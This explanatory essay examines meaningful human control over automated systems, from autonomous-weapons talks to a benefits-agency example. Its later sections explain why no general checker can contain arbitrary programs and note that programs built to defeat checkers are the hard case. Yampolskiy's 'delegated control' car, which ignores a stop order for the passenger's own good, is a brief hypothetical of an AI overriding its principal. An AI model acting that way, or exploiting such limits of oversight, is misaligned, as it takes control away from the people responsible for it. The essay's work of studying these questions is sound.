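# Meaningful human control over automated systems

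## What is the question about human control of automated systems?

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep enough control over a machine or program to direct what it does and to answer for the results. Campaigners on weapons brought the phrase into public debate in 2013, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers have since applied it to cars, hospitals and government offices. Few of them oppose human control, but they disagree about what it consists of. One person may consider a system under human control if somebody switched it on, while another may require that somebody know beforehand what it will do.

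An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, aircraft autopilots, programs that sort tax returns and driverless cars. Another is the AI agent, an AI system that is given a goal and chooses and takes its own steps towards it, usually with software tools. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) reserve the word "automation" for machines that follow fixed rules, and call a system "autonomous" when it uses AI to perform tasks by itself in a particular setting. Their history of the subject runs from the steam engine, which workers controlled with valves and switches, through the Unimate, a factory robot that repeated a sequence its engineers had written, to systems that learn from data. An engineer could read and change the Unimate's program, but the people who train a learning system often cannot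 say why it produced a given result, and the system may act faster than anyone can react.

Several parties are usually involved in one automated system. The designer builds it, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the operator is the person who runs it. They may work for different employers and never meet.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which the system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. When a human is in the loop, the system waits for someone to approve an action before carrying it out. When a human is on the loop, the system acts without approval, but someone watches and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is in a position to approve or stop what the system does. An air-defence battery could wait for an officer to approve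 each launch, launch unless the officer cancels, or launch with no officer at the console.

This vocabulary is useful but limited. It describes a person's place in the process, but not what she knows, how long she has to decide, or whether she could realistically do anything except agree. An officer counts as fully "in the loop" whether she has one second and a flashing light or an hour and a map.

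### How the phrase arose

The argument over that shortcoming began with weapons. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval, so its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Such a weapon need not use AI. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person makes the decisions about targets and force.

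Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, published a report in 2013 on autonomy in British weapon systems. Liu and Xu trace the term "meaningful human control" to that report. Since 2013, Article 36's papers have based the demand for such control on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, without being clearly aware of the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

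Under the first premise alone, an army could meet the demand for human control by having a soldier press a button whenever a light comes on. The second premise rules this out, and the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude it. Neither premise specifies how much more than pressing a button is required.

The United States had already adopted its own wording in November 2012, when its Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept those words when it revised the directive in 2023. This wording allows more than Article 36's does, because a commander can exercise judgment days before an attack, when she decides where to send a weapon and with what settings, and because the appropriate level may vary with the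 weapon and the mission.

Each wording has critics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, quote the disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard, who found "control" more precise than talk of a loop and less passive than "judgment". The United States, according to Liu and Xu, has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The criticism has some merit, because people who accept the phrase interpret it in incompatible ways. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Roorda thought NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons would preserve meaningful human control. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insisted that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. An army could use a weapon that picks its own targets under the first interpretation, provided that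 officers had planned the operation properly, but not under the second.

### Where the phrase stands in the weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Meaningful human control was a central theme from the first year, but the drafters later adopted other terms. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2025 the chair of the group of governmental experts asked whether the new term allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages its target, in questions reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Roorda and Asaro disagree about much the same issue.

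Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, treated the old and new terms as interchangeable in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It was less concerned about the change in terminology than about the deletion of a passage calling on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

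The final report, which the experts adopted by consensus in September 2026, did not restore the passage. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch also says that Russia and the United States weakened the text. Without those four properties, engineers have few criteria for testing a weapon.

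Some governments also stated narrow interpretations. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic UN transcript of the September session. Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, according to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

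At that conference, in November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but did not commit to binding rules. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

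### Beyond weapons

While diplomats debated the idea, others applied it beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about weapons but meant their account to cover self-driving cars as well. One of their starting cases is a 2016 crash in which a driver died because his car, in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as sky. In medicine, Liu and Xu argue that a physician who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. They call for similar authority over programs that assist judges.

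Some cases in public administration resemble that of the soldier at the console. In 2020 the United States revoked the visa waiver of Eyal Weizman, a London architect who investigates human rights abuses. By Weizman's account, the official who interviewed him said that an algorithm had identified a security threat and that he did not know what had triggered it. A human handled the case and spoke to Weizman, but could not explain the finding he was acting on.

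Decisions about visas or loans rarely kill anyone, as decisions on a battlefield can. But an agency may make thousands of them in a month, and a person who checks them all has little time for each. The case for human control over such decisions therefore cannot rest only on people's horror at machines that kill.

### Why people want control

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give human control three purposes. It should prevent harm by allowing a person to step in when a weapon malfunctions. It should keep someone responsible when a weapon breaches international law. And it should ensure that human beings, not machines, make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

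The three purposes answer three objections to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven collect from the literature. The first is that robots of the near future will not reliably tell combatants from civilians or judge what force is proportionate, so more wrongful deaths will follow. The second is that autonomous weapons may make it hard or impossible to hold military personnel responsible for a crime or an accident. The third, held by the Holy See among others, is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine becomes.

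These purposes can lead to different conclusions. If engineers built a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a concern with preventing harm might favour letting it operate without human intervention, and some writers have argued that it would be unethical not to use such weapons. The objection of principle would still apply. If someone asks for "human control" without saying which purpose it serves, it is unclear what would count as success.

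A responsibility gap occurs when an automated system does harm for which someone should be held responsible but no one fairly can be. For instance, if an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, its operator may have had no way to foresee the attack, and its designers may have had no say in where the army used it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

### Three notions of control

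"Control" can mean three different things in these arguments. The weakest is causal influence, which means that what people do makes some difference to what the system does. An engineer who writes a line of the system's code, a clerk who switches it on and a pedestrian who walks in front of its camera all have this influence, and none of them needs to understand the system or intend what it does. In this sense, every system that people build or start is under human control.

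The other extreme is complete prediction, where control means knowing in advance every output of a system and every effect of those outputs. Someone with this kind of control over a driverless car would know, before starting it, each turn of the wheel on the journey and what each turn would lead to, including which other drivers would brake and who would arrive late or get hurt. A critic who objects to a weapon because its operator cannot know exactly what it will strike leans towards this notion, though few critics would ask for complete prediction.

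Meaningful human control, in a stricter sense than the slogan's, lies between the two. It is the kind and degree of control that people need to direct a system by their reasons and to bear responsibility for it fairly. It requires bounded prediction, which is good evidence that a system's outcomes will stay within stated limits under stated conditions. For example, a car's maker might show that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on dry motorways, without predicting any particular journey. The control must also belong to the relevant human group, the people whose control matters morally in a given case because of their role, competence, authority or exposure to the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the notion precise with two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing requires that its results lead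 back to at least one suitable person.

### An invented example

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an automated system to look for claims it should stop paying. Each month the system checks 10,000 claims and flags 300 for suspension. About one flag in ten is wrong, so in a typical month about 30 of the flagged people are entitled to their money. A caseworker has two minutes to confirm each flag, or ten hours of review a month.

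A software company designed the system, the agency deploys it and the caseworker operates it. She is in the loop because the agency suspends a payment only after she confirms the flag. The claimants have no part in running the system, although they have the most to lose when it is wrong.

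## Is it enough that people influence what a system does?

The caseworker at the benefits agency can stop a suspension by refusing to confirm it, so what she does makes a difference to the outcome. If control is only causal influence, this is enough to put the system under human control. Philosophers have defined in detail what it takes for one thing to make a difference to another, and by their definitions this kind of control is easy to have.

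### Making a difference

The best-known account comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that people think of a cause as "something that makes a difference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis built his theory on a relation he called causal dependence. If two separate events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have happened if c had not happened. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. On this account, a lamp lit up because Anna pressed the switch if it would otherwise have stayed dark.

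This simple relation misses some causes when a backup would have produced the same effect. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died without her. Lewis therefore counted c as a cause of e if a chain of causal dependence leads from c to e. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. Likewise, a software company still caused what its program did even if a rival would otherwise have sold the agency a similar one.

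Lewis also counted an event as a cause if its effect would have been much less likely without it. Suppose a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and somebody turns a dial that makes an explosion much more likely. If the bomb goes off, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. The people who train a learning program can influence its results in the same way. They change how likely different results are, even though they may be unable to predict what the program will produce in a given case.

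Other philosophers define a cause as something that could be changed to change its effect. On their theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys, A causes B if the right kind of change to A would change B. The right kind of change is an intervention, a "surgical" change to A that could affect B only by way of A. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, because air pressure causes both the drop and the storm. To find out whether the benefits program's cut-off score affects suspensions, an analyst would change the cut-off and leave the claims, the staff and the rest of the code alone.

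Causing something does not imply controlling it, even if causes are understood as handles for changing their effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others define an intervention without mentioning human action, so that the theory also covers causes nobody can adjust, such as the moon's pull on the tides. A cause can therefore exist even if nobody can change it, or knows which change would produce the effect they want.

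### A test that every machine passes

Every artefact meets both definitions. It would have done nothing if nobody had built it. Somebody also chose its parts or wrote its code, and changing either one alone would change what it does. This is true of a hammer, a land mine, a chess program that beats its makers and a weapon that picks its own targets. It would even be true of a runaway machine that responded to no commands, because its behaviour would still depend on how people had made it.

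This leads to a short argument against the weak sense of control:

1. If control is causal influence, every automated system is under human control.
2. People who call for human control want to accept some systems and reject others.
3. A test that every system passes cannot tell the acceptable systems from the rest.

These people must therefore be calling for something more than causal influence. Influence is necessary for control, since nobody can control something they cannot affect, but it is not sufficient.

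The campaigners' worry does not depend on how the word "control" is used. A defender of the weak sense could accept that every system is under human control and say that the campaigners are worrying about nothing, but would still need another word for what the officer with an hour and a map has and the officer with one second lacks.

The defender could instead require that people have a large influence on what the system does. Some systems would fail that test, so the triviality argument would not apply to this requirement. But people can have a large influence on a system without having any control over it.

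### Traffic in a tunnel

A person can have a large effect on a system without controlling it. When a van breaks down in a road tunnel during the morning rush and the queue stretches across the town, the driver affects the traffic more than almost anyone else. But he cannot shorten the queue, send it down another street or free the ambulance stuck in it. A police officer who holds back one street at a nearby junction to let another go does control the cars there, though she affects far fewer of them than the driver does.

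The philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control in his 1984 book *Elbow Room* explains the difference. By his definition, A controls B if and only if A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants. The officer can make either street stop or go as she likes, while the van driver can only stop traffic, which he did not want to do.

*What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card made in collaboration with Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, divides Dennett's definition into an intention about the state of a thing and the ability to bring that state about. That ability depends on knowledge, so if a device has an unlabelled on/off switch, only a user who knows about the switch has control over the device. The card also describes an unmarked dial that lets a user steer left or right but not choose how far. It classes this as "bare control", which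 would probably fall short of meaningful control.

Dennett did not require control over everything that affects the outcome. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, illustrates the point with a footballer taking a free kick. A skilled player cannot control the wind, but he can allow for it or even use it, and he still controls the shot that goes in.

### Feedback

In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causation and control differ. A gunner causes the damage his shell does, but once he has fired, he cannot change where it lands. A drone pilot on the ground can change the drone's course throughout the flight. Dennett observes that her control depends on feedback loops.

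A feedback loop needs a target, a way of sensing the present state, a range of actions that can change that state, and a rule that picks the action most likely to bring it closer to the target. In a heating system, the target is the temperature on the dial, say 20 degrees. A thermometer measures the room's temperature. The actions are to run the boiler or stop it, and the rule is to run it when the room is colder than 20 degrees and stop it when warmer. If the thermometer sticks at 15 degrees, the boiler runs all night. The boiler then influences the room's temperature more than it did before, but nothing is controlling that temperature.

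The person who sets a thermostat's target also controls the temperature, although she never touches the boiler. A person can therefore hand over the whole loop to a machine and remain in control, provided that she can choose the target and the machine actually works towards it. Wheeler similarly argues that someone can sometimes control a thing that controls itself by controlling the conditions to which it responds.

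Control does not always need feedback. A player taking a free kick cannot correct the ball's flight once it has left his foot, just as the gunner cannot correct the shell's. He could still have put the ball in either corner of the goal because he knew how it would fly, and that satisfies the 1984 definition. Someone who cannot correct a thing later has to know more about it beforehand, and this applies equally to a commander who launches a weapon she cannot recall.

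### Large and deliberate contributions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control over an automated system. The operator usually has what look like the parts of a feedback loop (a screen, some buttons and instructions about what to achieve), but she may be able to influence only the less morally important parts of the process. She may also lack information or options, like the soldier who presses a button when a light comes on.

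They hold that even a substantive, intentional causal contribution might not be enough for meaningful human control. Suppose an officer launches a weapon on purpose, and nothing would have happened without her. She may be too exhausted or frightened to respond properly to what she sees, or she may misunderstand what the weapon can do. If she wrongly believes that it can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, she intends the launch but not the attack on the ambulance that follows.

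Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases with what people do under the influence of potent drugs or phobias. They take the comparison from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility requires more than a mental cause. For example, an agoraphobic man knows that somebody in the street needs help and that he could give it without serious risk. He agrees that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult and he stays inside. His behaviour is under causal control, because his own mind causes it, but it is not under rational control, because even a strong reason that he accepts does not change it. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people do not have meaningful control over an automated system that does not respond to the relevant human reasons, even though they cause its behaviour and it may work efficiently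 and achieve worthy goals.

Philosophers had already debated a version of this question about human action. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, traditional compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought that people are responsible for an act if their own desires and intentions cause it and no external force compels them. Present-day compatibilists reject this because a serious mental disorder may leave a person not responsible for an act even when his own desires and intentions cause it.

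A carpenter controls a hammer, even though the hammer does not respond to reasons, because she responds to them and has the hammer in her hand. If a child's fingers get in the way, she stops. The comparison with phobia applies when a system works for hours without anyone in the carpenter's position, or when the person in that position cannot stop it in time.

Some philosophers define causal control more strictly than Lewis defined causal dependence. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, discusses the control that people and AI systems have over their own actions. On his account, a person's intention is the difference-making cause of an action if she would not act without the intention, and would also act with it in other similar circumstances. For example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention she would keep her arm down, and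 with it she would raise her arm at similar meetings too.

List's definition can be extended to people's control over machines. An official would control a payment if it stopped when she intended it to stop and continued when she did not, both in this case and in similar ones. This rules out flukes, such as a careless click that happens to cancel the right payment. The phobia still counts as control, because the man's fear is one of his mental states and it keeps him indoors today and would do so on similar days. List does not consider causal control sufficient for free will, which he thinks also requires the ability to choose between alternatives.

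### Who influences the benefits system?

The software company's engineers influence the benefits system because they wrote the program. So do the managers who set the score at which the program flags a claim, and the legislators who decided who is entitled to benefits. If the program learned from old cases, the caseworkers who decided those cases also influence it. Banks supply the account records it checks, and the current caseworker confirms the flags.

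The claimants belong on the list too. Suppose one of them writes her monthly income in the box for weekly income. The program calculates her income as about four times what it is and flags her claim, and the caseworker, who has two minutes for the case, confirms the flag. If she had entered the right number, she would have kept her money, so her mistake counts as a cause on Lewis's theory. It also counts as a cause on the interventionist theory, because changing only that number would have changed the result, but nobody would conclude that she controls the agency's decisions.

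The agency could also change things that matter without changing the list. If it gave the caseworker twenty minutes for each flag instead of two, she would be in a much better position to catch mistakes, but the same people would influence the system.

Dennett's definition can tell them apart, but the answer depends on which states we consider. The caseworker can put any flagged payment into whichever state she wants, paid or suspended, so in that narrow sense she controls it. She presumably also wants everyone who is entitled to a payment to receive it, but she cannot ensure that if two minutes is too little time to tell the 30 wrong flags from the 270 right ones. The managers can raise or lower the number of flags by moving the cut-off. But if nobody at the agency later finds out which suspensions were mistaken, the managers' feedback loop contains no information about errors. They then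 control roughly how many people lose their money each month, but only influence how many of those people were entitled to it.

### Liability without control

Causal influence matters in some areas of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) require only relatively simple forms of causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make the software company pay for every wrongful suspension, regardless of what its engineers had foreseen.

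Holding a company liable for harm its system causes might be a good rule. Claimants would get compensation, and the company would have a reason to look for its mistakes. But the company would be liable even for harm it could not have prevented, so its liability is no evidence that it controls the system. A legislature also can't simply extend the same standard to punishment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court, however strong the political will.

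### "Just us"

Some philosophers think that only the people behind a machine can be held responsible for its acts. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, and argues that such weapons are impermissible because they create a responsibility gap. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, replies that there is no such gap.

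In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard argues that it is incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions and yet is not responsible for them. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, able to guide itself by reasons and to bear responsibility, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. If it is not an agent, as Robillard believes, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, such as programmers and commanders, and there are "no killer robots, just us". He sees no moral difference between a decision procedure that runs as software and one that an office full of workers carries out.

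Francis and Karhu argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do. One reason they give is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave, and this knowledge can affect what people do. If the argument succeeds, programming an act differs morally from performing it. But the argument is about which acts are permissible, so Robillard could accept it and still hold people responsible for whatever harm the machine does.

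His own qualifications are a stronger objection to the weak sense of control, because they imply that causing a harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it. He holds people in the causal chain responsible only to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have done otherwise. If no rational agent could have foreseen the harm, he treats it as an accident for which nobody is to blame, like any other unforeseeable malfunction.

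The training card from Dstl's project has an example that fits this view. A well-trained police dog acts out of character because its surroundings have changed. The handler has done nothing wrong if nobody could have expected the change, but she might be fully responsible if it was entirely predictable. Her causal contribution, bringing the dog, is the same in both cases.

Robillard's answer therefore depends on what people could have known, which may be little with newer systems. Zárdai (2023) writes in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that an autonomous agent is defined by the objectives it pursues, not its behaviour, so even its designers often struggle to predict what it will do. A reader who commented on Robillard's essay argued that when a weapon has learned how to select targets and then fires without approval, so many people have contributed, each so indirectly,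 that it is very hard to decide whom to judge. The reader concluded that there may be a responsibility gap in practice even if there is none in principle.

Robillard could reply that any large organisation has the same difficulty, since he attributes such blind spots to collective action in general, not to the machine's autonomy. He also wants people to examine how the organisation behind a weapon works so that they can prevent the next harm. But they can prevent it only if somebody in that organisation can foresee it and stop it, and a person can be part of the causal chain without being able to do either.

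## Must people be able to predict everything a system will do?

If people can prevent only the harm that somebody foresees, full control might seem to require foreseeing everything. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control over an AI system roughly as the ability to fully predict what it will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider thinks nobody could have such control over the most advanced systems and recommends managing their risks instead.

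Predicting everything a system will do, including the effects, requires knowing which inputs it will receive, what output it will produce for each one, and what consequences each output will have. A manager at the benefits agency would have to know which claims will arrive next month, which ones the program will flag, and what will happen to everyone whose payment stops.

### What the world will supply

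The manager cannot predict next month's claims, because they depend on who loses a job, who falls ill and who makes a mistake on the form. Listing every claim that anyone could submit would not help, because such lists quickly become too long to use. For example, a picture of 28 by 28 dots has 784 dots, and if each is either black or white, there are 2<sup>784</sup> possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. The cameras on a driverless car supply far larger pictures, in colour, many times a second.

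Designers may also not know what to put on the list. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Seshia and colleagues that it may be impossible even to identify which features of an AI system's surroundings matter. For example, a car designer could list trucks and bright skies without thinking of a white truck that looks like sky.

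Some inputs also come from chaotic processes, such as the weather, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until it changes the outcome. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. To forecast ten days further ahead with the same accuracy, a meteorologist would have to measure today's weather about a thousand times more precisely, and for twenty days about a million times. Every instrument has some error, which limits how far ahead she can forecast, even if she knows the laws of physics perfectly and nothing happens by chance.

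### What the system will produce

The manager can run the program on a claim she already has to find out what it will do with that claim. To know the output for every possible claim, she would have to run them all or find a shortcut.

Reading a program that an engineer wrote by hand is often a shortcut to predicting its results. Anyone who reads the line "flag the claim if monthly income exceeds 2,000" knows the result for a vast number of claims. A program trained on old cases consists largely of numbers set during training, sometimes billions of them. An engineer can read them all and still not know what the program will do with an unfamiliar claim. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such machines do, because nobody can predict it.

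Mathematicians have proved that nobody can build a checking program that reads the code of any other program and always reports correctly whether that program will ever do harm.

### Rice's theorem and the problem of harm

The proof goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on itself. The program would run forever if the checker's answer was "it stops", and stop if the answer was "it runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

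In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as ever printing the word "yes", no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can determine by counting them.

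Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. Their argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input, and always determine correctly whether running that program on that input will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and afterwards does something that harms people.
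3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I, because if T runs forever, the harmful step never comes.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore also settle whether T stops on I.
5. No procedure can settle that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

Containing a program here means blocking it when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. No general procedure can do this, because it would have to decide whether any given program would harm people, which is impossible to do for every program. The argument works for any definition of harm, as long as a program can do at least one harmful thing.

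Even a short, clear program can be hard to predict. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run a program, under the rule that it must never open a safe. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted this. The gatekeeper could therefore understand every line of the program and still not know whether it would ever open the safe. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but this does not prove that the program will never open it.

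The gatekeeper could at least catch a violation by watching, because the safe would open. Watching can't reveal violations of some other rules. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, a year-long wait doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may still come tomorrow.

Real computers have limited memory, and people care about what a program does over a limited time, such as this year. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit for some programs. Limiting the kind of program helps only partly. Many neural networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, so someone could in principle test every input. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking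 such a network over all its inputs is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the networks grow.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern all programs at once, so they do not imply that any particular program is unpredictable, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that particular operating systems work as specified.

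Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues agree about ordinary software. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, observes that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that it won't. Pérez-Acle's simulations partly support this confidence. He ran 2.2 million random programs, as well as programs designed to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstacle arises from deliberate design and is not typical. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a program whose author wants to get past the checker.

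The dispute is therefore about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program on any input, so the theorem applies to it. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since people do not need it to solve arbitrary problems. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that engineers can verify only highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what useful machines will need, and the theorem does not establish it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further than CSER and denies that Rice's theorem can in general settle whether a machine has a trait such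 as being contained.

Engineers can also design a program so that they can guarantee some of its behaviour without analysing all of it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any output that breaks the rule with a harmless one. The benefits agency could add a few lines of code that discard every flag after the 300th each month. Its engineers could then prove that the system never passes on more than 300 flags a month, even though they could not predict any of them.

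How well the method works depends on the rule. A filter that discarded every mistaken flag would have to determine who is entitled to benefits, which is the problem the agency bought the program to solve. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rule is the main practical difficulty. Their guarantee also requires the program to finish, because the filter needs an output to check.

### What follows from an output

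A proof about a program usually covers its output but not the effects of that output. If the program stops a claimant's payment, she may borrow from her sister, miss the rent or appeal. If she misses the rent, her landlord may wait or evict her. Even if only five people each choose among three options on four occasions, there are 3<sup>20</sup> possible courses of events, or about 3.5 billion.

People also react to the system. Once claimants learn that a particular answer affects the program's decisions, some will answer differently, and the manager's forecast of next month's claims will be out of date. The system's effects also have no natural end. An eviction may change which school a child attends and whom she marries. To predict everything, the manager would have to know all this before switching the system on.

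### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger wants it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would be good for him. Yampolskiy argues that people give up safety under explicit control and give up control under delegated control, and that the two kinds in between trade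 one for the other without guaranteeing either.

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue that no AI can be under complete explicit control. An AI given the order "Disobey!" disobeys whether or not it follows the order. But a soldier could not carry out that order either, and officers still command soldiers. The paradox shows that nothing can obey every conceivable order, and controlling a car or an army doesn't require that.

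In an earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but by definition a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person. The proof is about predicting particular decisions precisely and consistently. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance, and that they can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps.

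Yampolskiy quotes several researchers who are less pessimistic about control than he is. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem is extremely hard, but objects that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Paul Christiano thinks the lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists. Everitt and Hutter point out that people have one key advantage over a more intelligent machine, because they choose its goals.

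Yampolskiy answers that none of these researchers has proved that control is possible, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think it is. He also holds that partial safety is not enough when a single failure could end humanity. Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, a notice for his later book, reports his conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled.

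This conclusion is about how much risk people should accept, and someone could agree with it without thinking that control means complete prediction. The operators of a nuclear reactor need much stronger evidence of safety than the owner of a toaster does, but they do not need to know the path of every neutron.

### A standard that nobody meets

People build some systems to find what they cannot find themselves. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, did not know which moves their programs would choose. As Yampolskiy notes, they could predict only that the program would try to win. A developer who could have foreseen every move could have beaten the champion herself, and would not have needed the program except perhaps to save effort.

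Many other systems are meant to save effort, and requiring people to predict every result would defeat that purpose too. The benefits program checks 10,000 claims a month. If the caseworker had to work out each result beforehand, at two minutes a claim, she would need about 333 hours a month instead of the ten she spends now.

The agency can avoid some of this work by holding back the program's results until someone has seen them. The caseworker then knows which claims the program has flagged before anyone loses money. But she learned this from the program rather than by predicting it, and she still doesn't know what each suspension will lead to. This approach also wouldn't work for a car that must brake within half a second, because nobody would have time to check the decision first.

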